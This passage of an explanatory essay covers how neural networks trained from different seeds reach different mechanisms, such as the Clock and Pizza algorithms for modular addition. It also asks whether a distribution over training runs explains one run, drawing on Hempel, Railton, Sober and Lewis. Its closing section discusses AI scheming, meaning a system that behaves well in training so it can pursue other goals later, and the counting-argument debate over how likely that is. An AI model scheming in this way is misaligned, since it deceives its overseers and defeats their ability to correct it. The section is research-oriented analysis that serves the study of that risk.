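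Many of these networks place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. An earlier study by Neel Nanda and others had found that such a network adds the two angles, using trigonometric identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which an attention layer can do.

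They found that other networks average the two points on the circle instead. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can compute the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around these lines look like slices.

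The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, and k is the number of steps around the circle between one number and the next. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. For 1 and 7 on the clock face, the midpoint is the centre, so every Pizza score is zero. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. In one network that Zhong and colleagues studied, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and all six together gave 100%.

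Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention pattern the network could learn, to see when each algorithm appears. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, and networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the Clock. The transition point depended on the network's width. They say that initialisation can also make a difference, but their main experiments varied attention, and in some cases width, from run to run, so those experiments don't show how often the seed alone determines which algorithm the network learns.

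Many networks also remained unexplained. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, and the share was about 6% to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked more directly at variation between seeds. They trained networks on several kinds of composition, including doing one of the 120 rearrangements of five objects after another. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. There are several representations, and the simplest useful one assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

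According to Chughtai and colleagues, networks look up the matrices for their two inputs, multiply them and compare the product with each possible answer. The network they examined most closely used two representations, which together accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its output scores. It learned one after about 250 passes through the data and the other after about 50,000.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds learned the same general algorithm but differed in which representations they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and choosing a representation means choosing the number k. The researchers conclude that "weak universality" holds, meaning that common principles govern the solutions, but not "strong universality", in which every network would have the same features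 and circuits.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder gives a set of candidates, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

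This exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but a network can use approximate sets. For example, a hidden unit's response might follow a wave with k = 17. From 0 to 7, the wave goes through 17 × 7/59 cycles, which is two full cycles and 1/59 of another, so the unit responds almost equally to 0, 7, 14 and other numbers a few steps of 7 from 0. When the unit is active, it raises the scores of candidate answers that are a few steps of 7 apart. Units with other values of k group the numbers differently, and only the right answer gets a high score from all of them.

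McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many different values of k a network needs. Suppose it picks m values at random for addition modulo n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four values are enough when n = 59, and eight when n = 5,900. In the paper's experiments, the number of values that Clock, Pizza and simpler networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

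This simplifies the account, because one description covers networks that earlier work had treated separately. But networks that follow the same abstract algorithm can still fail in different ways when we damage them. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Clock network and a Pizza network, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

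The question also remains open for the rearrangement task. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and others trained networks under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues but found circuits based on exact sets of rearrangements instead of matrix multiplication. They regard this as refuting the earlier account. If so, the two groups disagree about how to describe the same kind of network, and a count of mechanisms would depend on who analyzed the networks.

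### Several seeds of a language model

Language models are much harder to dissect, and few studies compare their internals across seeds. PolyPythias (2025) helps by providing additional training runs of Pythia models with different seeds. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott used such runs to study how models handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb".

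Rivière and Trott examined attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each have their own attention pattern. In the main version of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, two heads in the same layer attended from "lamb" to the word before it. Disabling them reduced the match between the model's internal representations and human judgments of meaning more than disabling other heads in that layer did.

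The two heads seemed to do the same job until Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of". The second head apparently attends to whatever word comes just before the noun, which was the helpful word in the original sentences. Comparing attention patterns on those sentences alone would have suggested that both heads had the same role.

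Rivière and Trott then repeated their analysis of how heads develop, using the same model's nine other seeds, and they report that heads specialise differently from seed to seed. They warn that a result from one model may not hold in another, even if both have the same architecture and see the same data in the same order.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found more similarity. They trained a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads from four seeds, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data. They then slightly varied each head's weights and measured how the loss on a particular token covaried with the overall loss. This gave each token in its context a list of 16 numbers, one per head.

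When Wang and colleagues plotted these lists in two dimensions, similar kinds of token, such as spaces, digits and the ends of words, appeared in similar places for all four seeds. They call the overall structure and its development "remarkably similar", with some differences.

These results are consistent with the variation that Rivière and Trott saw. The plot depends on which tokens have similar lists, and renumbering the heads would not change that. Two models could therefore give nearly the same plot even if different heads did the corresponding jobs. Most of the variation in the lists, about 95% in the main model, also lies along a single direction that mainly reflects an average over all the heads. Similar plots are good evidence that two models are organised in broadly the same way, but weaker evidence that their circuits are identical.

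### How long the initial weights matter

If training erased every effect of the initial weights, we might expect runs to differ less in mechanism. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested part of this premise in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5, and averaged the results over ten seeds at each scale.

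With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, training accuracy reached at least 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With the adaptive methods Adam, AdamW and Muon, test accuracy varied by only 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points across scales.

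SGD could lose its dependence on the scale too. With a larger learning rate, momentum, a penalty on large weights and altered copies of the training images, the spread fell to zero and test accuracy was 94.2%. Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes is the wrong measure of how much a run has moved on from its start. For the random effects of SGD, they propose

T = (1/b) Σ η²

where b is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all training steps. Multiplying the learning rate by ten therefore has as much effect as training for a hundred times as many steps.

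The networks in this experiment use batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights just before it. Changing the initial scale should hardly change which functions random networks compute, so the posterior should stay nearly the same. If so, the drop of about 26 points under SGD with a low learning rate must come from training, much like the effect of large initial weights that Peleg and Hein found in small ReLU networks.

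But even if scale no longer has an effect, the seed still might. Das and colleagues compared average accuracies, so their networks could have reached the same score with different functions or mechanisms. In modular addition, for example, networks can all reach 100% accuracy and still use different values of k.

### What a distribution over mechanisms would require

To define a distribution over mechanisms, we would need a rule for when two networks have the same mechanism. For the modular addition networks, the number of mechanisms depends heavily on the rule. If networks only need to follow the same abstract algorithm, the Clock and the Pizza are one mechanism under McCracken and colleagues' account. If the networks must also respond alike when we remove a circle, there are at least two mechanisms. If they must use the same values of k, there are far more. Modulo 59, k has 29 distinct values,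 so a network that uses four of them could use any of 23,751 sets.

None of these rules is right for every purpose. The abstract algorithm may be enough to tell whether a finding about one network will transfer to another, but editing a network requires knowing which parts to change.

Even the list of components behind a prediction depends on how we measure their contributions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) examined which components of language models produce a single predicted token. Some components raise the token's score and others lower it. A prediction rests on thousands of components if we measure each one's share of all contributions regardless of sign, but only dozens if we measure its share of the net score. In Oskin's main model, 53 components typically carry 90% of the net score. Keeping only eight components at the position of the prediction and setting the others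 there to zero is enough to produce the same token.

We would also need to dissect many runs. If a second mechanism occurs in 20% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of four runs is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For a mechanism that occurs in 1% of runs, we would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Oskin trained eight models that differed only in initialisation and data order, and three failed to reach the quality of the others, so the number of usable runs can be smaller than planned.

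Zhong and colleagues could sort large numbers of networks because they had automatic tests for the Clock and the Pizza. They could design these tests only after someone had figured out how each algorithm works, and the tests don't explain the many networks that use neither. Nobody has a comparable test for whole mechanisms in large language models.

If we had the complete distribution and it put nearly all its probability on one mechanism, we could predict a new network's mechanism without examining it. If it instead gave the Clock 70% and the Pizza 30%, we would still have to examine the network to find out which it used.

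Some details would remain unpredictable even then. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 59, we get an equivalent addition problem in which the values of k have changed places. So if the initial weights treat all the numbers alike and the training pairs are a random sample, every value of k must be equally likely. Zhong and colleagues learned from the circles in their Pizza network's embeddings that it relied mainly on the values 17, 3 and 44.

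## Does a distribution over runs explain one run?

Suppose we train one network on the 10,000 digits, and it mislabels two of the 100 test images. We can learn from the experiments of Mingard and colleagues how often other runs ended at the same labelling and roughly how much of parameter space produces it. It is less clear whether either number helps explain why our network ended up with this labelling. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about the general question of what explains the outcome of a process that could have turned out differently.

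### Does the probability have to be high?

Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. General laws and the circumstances must together entail the event or, if the laws are only statistical, make it highly probable. Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) illustrates this with infectious mononucleosis, which makes the lymph glands swell in 99% of cases. If Jones catches it and his glands swell, the 99% probability explains the swelling on Hempel's account, but if they don't swell, the account offers no explanation.

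The relevant probability depends on what we know about Jones. Suppose he has had the disease before without any swelling, and such patients have a 90% chance of no swelling the next time. We can then explain why his glands did not swell, but we could no longer explain swelling if it occurred. Hempel's rule is to put Jones in the narrowest class we know he belongs to that changes the probability of the outcome. Hempel (1968) revised the wording of this rule to repair a defect, but kept the basic idea.

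On this view, the distribution over runs explains some facts about our digit network and not others. A few tens of functions together have 90% of the probability. If there are thirty, their average probability is 3%, which is far too low for Hempel to accept an explanation of why a run ended at a particular one. But the probability that a run ends at one of the thirty is 90%, so he could accept an explanation of why it ended somewhere in that group.

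He could also accept an explanation of why the network makes few errors. The SGD runs averaged 1.88 errors per 100 images, so at most 1.88/20 of them, or 9.4%, can have made 20 or more. More than 90% of runs therefore made fewer than 20 errors, although only about one in seven billion possible labellings has so few.

Railton objects to this combination with the example of a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel can explain why the wheel halted on red, but not why it halted at that particular stop, because each stop has a probability of only 1%. Yet the wheel can't halt on red without halting at a particular red stop. Similarly, a run can't end among the thirty functions without ending at a particular one.

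Mellor argued in 1976 that a good explanation must make its outcome highly probable. In his view, smoking does not explain a smoker's cancer well if the probability of cancer given smoking is below one half, and raising the probability matters only because it helps to make the probability high. By this standard, the training recipe does not explain well why the two-weight unit ended at +−−, which has a probability of 3/8 under small perceptron steps.

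### Improbable outcomes of a known process

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that with a chance process, we come to understand the process itself, and "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that we could treat them as certain in any decision. Railton agrees with the general claim but sees no reason for the exception. If understanding the process is what counts, it should not matter whether the outcome's probability is 0.99 or 0.01.

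Salmon came to a similar conclusion. He thought that high probability "has no particular virtue" and that an explanation should get the objective probabilities right. In the model he developed around 1971, we explain an outcome by listing the factors that change its probability, including those that lower it. We keep dividing the cases by such factors until no further factor changes the probability.

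We can do this completely for the two-weight unit. The table gives the probability that the unit ends at +−− after training with small perceptron steps on the example "(1,0) is plus".

| What we know about the starting weights | Probability of +−− |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 |
| w₂ is negative | 3/4 |
| w₂ is negative and w₁ is positive | 1/2 |
| w₂ is negative, and w₁ is positive but smaller in size | 1 |
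| both are negative | 1 |

Learning that w₂ is negative raises the probability, and then learning that w₁ is positive lowers it. Once we have taken every relevant factor into account, every probability is 0 or 1. The explanation then uses only facts about where the run started and how the rule changes the weights, not the 3/8. Hempel's rule about the narrowest class gives the same result if we know the starting weights.

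Railton asks for both the right probabilities and an account of the mechanism that produces them. His main example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. The particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high, so classical physics does not allow the particle to escape. Quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of tunnelling through. The mean life of the nucleus is 6.5 billion years, so its chance of decaying in any given year is about one in 6.5 billion.

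Railton explains the decay by deriving this law from the theory of tunnelling, applying it to the individual nucleus to get its probability of decay, and adding that the nucleus did decay. This does not show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. Railton thinks that is correct, because neither is true. If the theory is complete, there is nothing more to say about why the nucleus decayed.

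He uses a barometer to show why the mechanism matters. We can predict bad weather from a falling barometer, but the barometer does not cause it. The explanation improves if we add that a falling barometer indicates falling air pressure, which brings bad weather. Even then, we don't know why the weather will turn bad until someone describes how a change in pressure affects it.

By this standard, each of the two distributions over functions supplies only part of an explanation. P_OPT(f|S) describes the process that trained the network, since it is the frequency with which training ends at each function. But when we estimate it by counting runs, it only summarises what usually happens, like the 99% figure for swollen glands. The posterior P_B(f|S) has a theory behind it, because we can calculate it from the architecture and the data, but it describes drawing parameters until they fit the data,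 which is not how the network was trained.

So the posterior is something like a barometer. The architecture affects both the posterior and the outcome of training, just as air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. To explain the outcome rather than just predict it, we need to know how the architecture affects gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues argue that functions with large volumes should have large basins of attraction, but this is only a heuristic sketch of that explanation.

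### What the probability over seeds measures

Railton also requires the process to be a matter of chance. In his words, "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." The exceptions to the 99% rule for swollen glands might come from a hidden condition that 1% of patients have from the start. The 99% would then be the share of patients without the condition, and each patient's outcome would have a non-probabilistic explanation. Railton reports that Hempel had come to accept this restriction too.

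Training runs fit this description. If we fix the seed, the software and the order in which the processors add numbers, a run can produce only one function, just as each patient either has the hidden condition or does not. So if Railton is right, a probability over seeds can't explain any single run, though we may need it to make predictions.

A function's probability is the share of possible starting conditions that lead to it. For the two-weight unit, 3/8 of starting directions lead to +−−, and this share is the same for every starting distribution that makes all directions equally likely. But if we drew both weights from positive numbers only, every run would end at +++. The probability therefore depends on how we choose to distribute the starting weights, and doesn't depend on which starting weights a particular run had.

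For a large network, even this share is an idealisation. If the seed is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion seeds, but the 100 test images have about 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings, so almost all labellings have no seed that leads to them. The formulas describe a draw from an ideal Gaussian distribution, while the available seeds give a large but finite sample from it.

We could introduce real chance by choosing the seed with a device that detects radioactive decay. Railton's model would then apply to the choice of seed, and through it to the outcome of the run. But if someone later typed in the same seed by hand, the run would go through the same steps and end with the same weights. It would be odd if we could explain the first network by chance and not the second. The source of the seed matters if we ask why this run took place rather than another, but it doesn't affect how the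 run proceeds from that seed.

Railton's restriction also excludes the probabilities that people use for gambling devices, weather forecasts and classical thermodynamics, if those come only from variation in unknown initial conditions. He recognises that this is a serious drawback, but is willing to accept that these probabilities are useful without being explanatory. One might instead conclude that the share of initial conditions that lead to an outcome can be explanatory without being a physical chance.

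### Endings that most starts reach

*Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) describes a kind of explanation that depends on what would have happened from many starting points. Its main example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why there are about as many men as women. If males become more common, parents who tend to have daughters have more grandchildren on average, so that tendency spreads and pushes the ratio back towards equality. If females become more common, the opposite happens. We don't need to know the ratio in any past year, because the population would have reached equality from any ratio except all males or all females.

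The two-weight unit's answer to the training example has a simple equilibrium explanation. The rule raises w₁ whenever it is negative and stops when it is positive, so every run ends with plus on (1,0), wherever w₁ starts. But if training stops at the first success, there is no equilibrium explanation of why a run ended at +−−, because other starts lead to +−+ or +++.

The digit network is similar. Training runs from different starts reach different functions, so we can't explain why a run reached its particular function by saying that nearly every start leads to it. But most starts do lead to some function with few errors, and an equilibrium explanation could explain why.

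That explanation would still lack the main part of Fisher's, an account of what pushes the ratio back. A count of runs shows only that most starts lead to few errors. The posterior is even further from an equilibrium explanation. Guess and check draws each parameter setting independently, so there is no starting point to move away from, and a function's high posterior probability means only that many parameter settings compute it.

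Sober thinks equilibrium explanations are not causal, because they don't describe the earlier state of the population and the forces that actually changed it. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, Rice (2013) likewise argues that many explanations of this kind do not accurately represent the causes at work.

Skow (2017) disagrees in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*. He argues that the reasons why an event happened are its causes, and that these differ from the reasons why those causes count as reasons. If Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it, Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact. Jill's throw is a reason why the catch counts as a reason, but it is not a reason why the window is intact.

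In the sex-ratio example, Skow thinks the cause is that the past population was never all male or all female. The exact ratio in the year 1000 is too specific to be the cause, because other ratios would have led to the same result. Fisher's account of what would have happened from each ratio explains why the less specific fact is a cause.

This works well for the two-weight unit. If a run ends at +++, it does so because w₂ started positive, not because w₂ started at exactly 0.3. The starting sign of w₂ matters because the training example never changes w₂, while training makes w₁ positive wherever it starts. Half of all starts have a positive w₂, but the explanation of this run would be the same if only one in a million did.

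So if Skow is right, the fraction of starts that lead to few errors is not itself a reason why our digit network makes few errors. The cause would be some feature that its starting weights share with most others, and nobody has identified that feature. We can infer from the fraction only that the feature is common.

Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a more permissive causal account that allows equilibrium explanations and several explanations of one event. On such a view, we could explain the same run by what most sets of starting weights have in common or by the run's own starting weights, depending on what we want to know.

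### Why this function rather than that one?

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, and each of those has its own causes. Nobody could list them all, so every real explanation gives only part of the history.

The information can be very abstract. We can explain an event by saying only that it came from a kind of process that tends to produce such events, even if we can't describe the process. Lewis defends the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's explanation gives little information, but it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each buyer a real sleeping drug.

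"The run ended at this function because it started in the function's basin of attraction" is informative in the same limited way. It rules out, for example, that someone replaced the weights after training. Saying that most starts lead to low error also gives information about our network's history, namely that nothing unusual had to happen. So on Lewis's account, citing a distribution can help explain one run, but it may be a very small part of the full explanation.

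Lewis also distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Lipton uses a race to show that a cause may answer one contrastive question and not another. Suppose Johnson wins at high altitude, where he does especially well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why he won rather than Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist.

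In the two-weight unit, a negative w₂ plays the same part as the altitude. If a run starts at (−0.695, −0.4) and ends at +−−, the negative w₂ explains why it did not end at +++. But +−+ also requires a negative w₂, so we need the negative starting value of w₁ to explain why the run ended at +−− instead of +−+. When w₁ starts negative, training with small steps stops just after w₁ becomes positive, while it is still smaller in magnitude than w₂.

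On Lewis's model, as Lipton presents it, an event explains why P happened rather than Q if it caused P and would not have caused Q, had Q happened instead. Lipton thinks this test is too easy to pass. Suppose two universities both invite a philosopher, and he visits one of them. The invitation from that university would not have caused a visit to the other, so it passes the test. But the other university invited him too, so the invitation doesn't explain why he chose one over the other. Lipton therefore requires that the cause of P have no counterpart for Q.

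Suppose a hard test image could be a 4 or a 9, and our network labels it odd. The training set contains nines that look like it, and these helped cause that label. They would not have been a cause of the label "even", so they pass Lewis's test. But the training set also contains fours that look like the image. Every run used the same nines and fours, so neither can explain why our run labeled the image odd when others labeled it even.

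The same argument applies to the distribution as a whole. It depends on the architecture, the training data, the optimiser and the rule for drawing the starting weights. These were the same in every run, so they cannot explain why our run ended at one of the few tens of functions and another run ended at a different one. The other function may even be more probable under the distribution. In the earlier example with three hard images, a run is less likely to get only the first one wrong than to get all three right. If our run got only the first one wrong, the distribution gave us a reason to expect a different result.

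To explain why our run classified the image as odd, we would have to know which features of its starting point led to that answer, as we do for the two-weight unit. The seed differs between runs, but knowing it is not enough to identify those features.

The distribution is much better at explaining why our network has a low error rather than a high one. Hardly any runs of the same recipe have a high error, so the useful comparison is with other recipes. When researchers increased the spread of the weights in tanh networks, or trained on partly random labels, the errors increased. The usual spread of weights and the clean labels therefore help explain the low error, and we can use the distribution over functions to explain how they affect it.

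Even this explanation depends on the task, because it assumes that the functions the architecture favours label digits correctly. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that recent accounts assume such a link between simplicity and generalisation without proving it.

### Filtering networks and changing them

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The entrance rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on how that child learned to read. Sober argued that natural selection is like the entrance rule because it explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why an individual has it. Karen Neander replied that this overlooks how selection builds on its own results. When selection spreads one small improvement, it makes the next more likely to arise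 in creatures that already have the first, so it helps explain how a complex trait came to exist. Sober accepted that selection can affect which traits arise later, but still denied that it explains why a given individual has its traits.

Guess and check resembles the entrance rule. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as what we get by sampling parameters at random and "selecting only those that are compatible" with the training set. The data determine which networks we keep, but they don't change any weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in steps, each starting from the result of the last, so it is more like the cumulative process that Neander has in mind.

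This suggests an argument against using the posterior to explain one trained network. Guess-and-check is a filter, so it can explain why the networks we keep fit the data, but not why a particular network does. Training can explain why a particular network fits, because it made the network fit. So even if guess-and-check and gradient descent were equally likely to reach any given function, the explanation of an individual network's fit would be different.

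In the two-weight unit, guess and check and small perceptron steps both reach +++ with probability 1/2. With guess and check, every network that ends there was drawn with two positive weights. With perceptron steps, only half of the runs that end there started with two positive weights. In the other half, w₁ started negative and training on the example made it positive.

One objection is that the argument depends on what counts as the same network. If a program stores each new random draw in the same part of memory, we might say that guess and check keeps changing one network until it fits. Much of the biological debate also depends on whether an individual could have had different parents or genes and still been the same individual.

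We can avoid this problem by asking how the result depends on the data. Suppose we add a training example that the final network already gets right, and repeat the procedure with the same random numbers. Guess and check will always return the same network, because the draws it rejected before still fail and the one it accepted still passes.

Gradient descent may return a different network when we add a training example that the earlier network already got right. For example, the run that starts at (−0.695, −0.4) with steps of 0.01 ends at (0.005, −0.4). The resulting unit also outputs plus on the input (1, −1), because 0.005 + 0.4 is positive. Suppose we add "(1, −1) is plus" to the training set and rerun from the same start, alternating between the two examples. The unit initially gets both wrong. After ten corrections for each, the weights are (−0.495, −0.5) and the unit gets the new example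 right. The old example needs another fifty corrections, and the run ends at (0.005, −0.5). The function on the original inputs is still +−−, but w₂ has changed.

Filtering weights is different from changing them, however we count networks. Filtering uses the data only to decide whether to keep or reject the weights, whereas training uses the data to change their values along the way.

In some runs, training acts only as a filter. If the unit starts at (0.9, −0.4), it already gets the training example right, so its weights never change. Training then explains only why we kept those weights. Such runs are common for a unit with one training example, but a random network would almost never label 10,000 digits correctly before training.

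Barak and colleagues studied a task that shows the difference on a larger scale, in which a network has to find which k of its n inputs to multiply. Suppose n = 10 and the training set contains all 1,024 possible inputs. Only one function fits, so any method that succeeds will find it, and the two distributions will be identical. But guess and check has to keep drawing until it happens to draw that function, whereas gradient descent gets information about the relevant inputs from its first steps.

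Barak and colleagues prove that, for one simplified architecture trained by gradient descent in very small steps, the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the time before training succeeds. The weights are already moving towards the solution during this period, but a filter based only on accuracy would have almost no information to use. This supports the claim that equal outcomes can have different explanations, although Barak and colleagues study how training finds the solution, not what counts as explaining an individual network.

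The argument leaves the main claim of Mingard and colleagues mostly intact. They say that networks in general generalise because the bias towards good functions is largely present before training. If the two distributions were equal, they would have the same average error, and we could calculate it from the posterior without knowing anything about gradients. But the posterior would not describe how our network came to have its weights. Two methods that reach the same function equally often may also tend to reach it with different internal mechanisms.

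A filter can also answer a question about one network, if we word it carefully. "Why does the network we are using fit the data?" can mean "why are we using one that fits?", and the answer is that we rejected the ones that didn't. It can also mean "why does this network, with these weights, fit?" If we found the network by guess and check, the only history we can give is that the random number generator produced those weights, whereas if we trained it by gradient descent, we can cite the training examples and the changes they caused.

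### Counting possible schemers

The difference between counting functions and measuring parameter space also matters in a dispute about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than not. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Evan Hubinger replied that one should measure how much of parameter space produces each kind of network instead of counting functions, and that this measure favours simple functions and so does not predict that networks will fail to generalise. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a 2023 report on scheming,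 relied on a looser version of the argument, in which the variety of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously, without claiming that all goals are equally likely. The evidence on random networks supports Belrose and Pope against anyone who gives every function the same probability, but it also supports Hubinger's point that parameter space is the better thing to measure. It doesn't show whether schemers would occupy more of that space than other systems that do equally well in training. To find out, we would need to estimate both volumes for large models, but existing methods work only for small networks or for the region around one trained network. And since training can depart from the posterior, even a good estimate of the volumes would not by itself give the probability that training produces a schemer.
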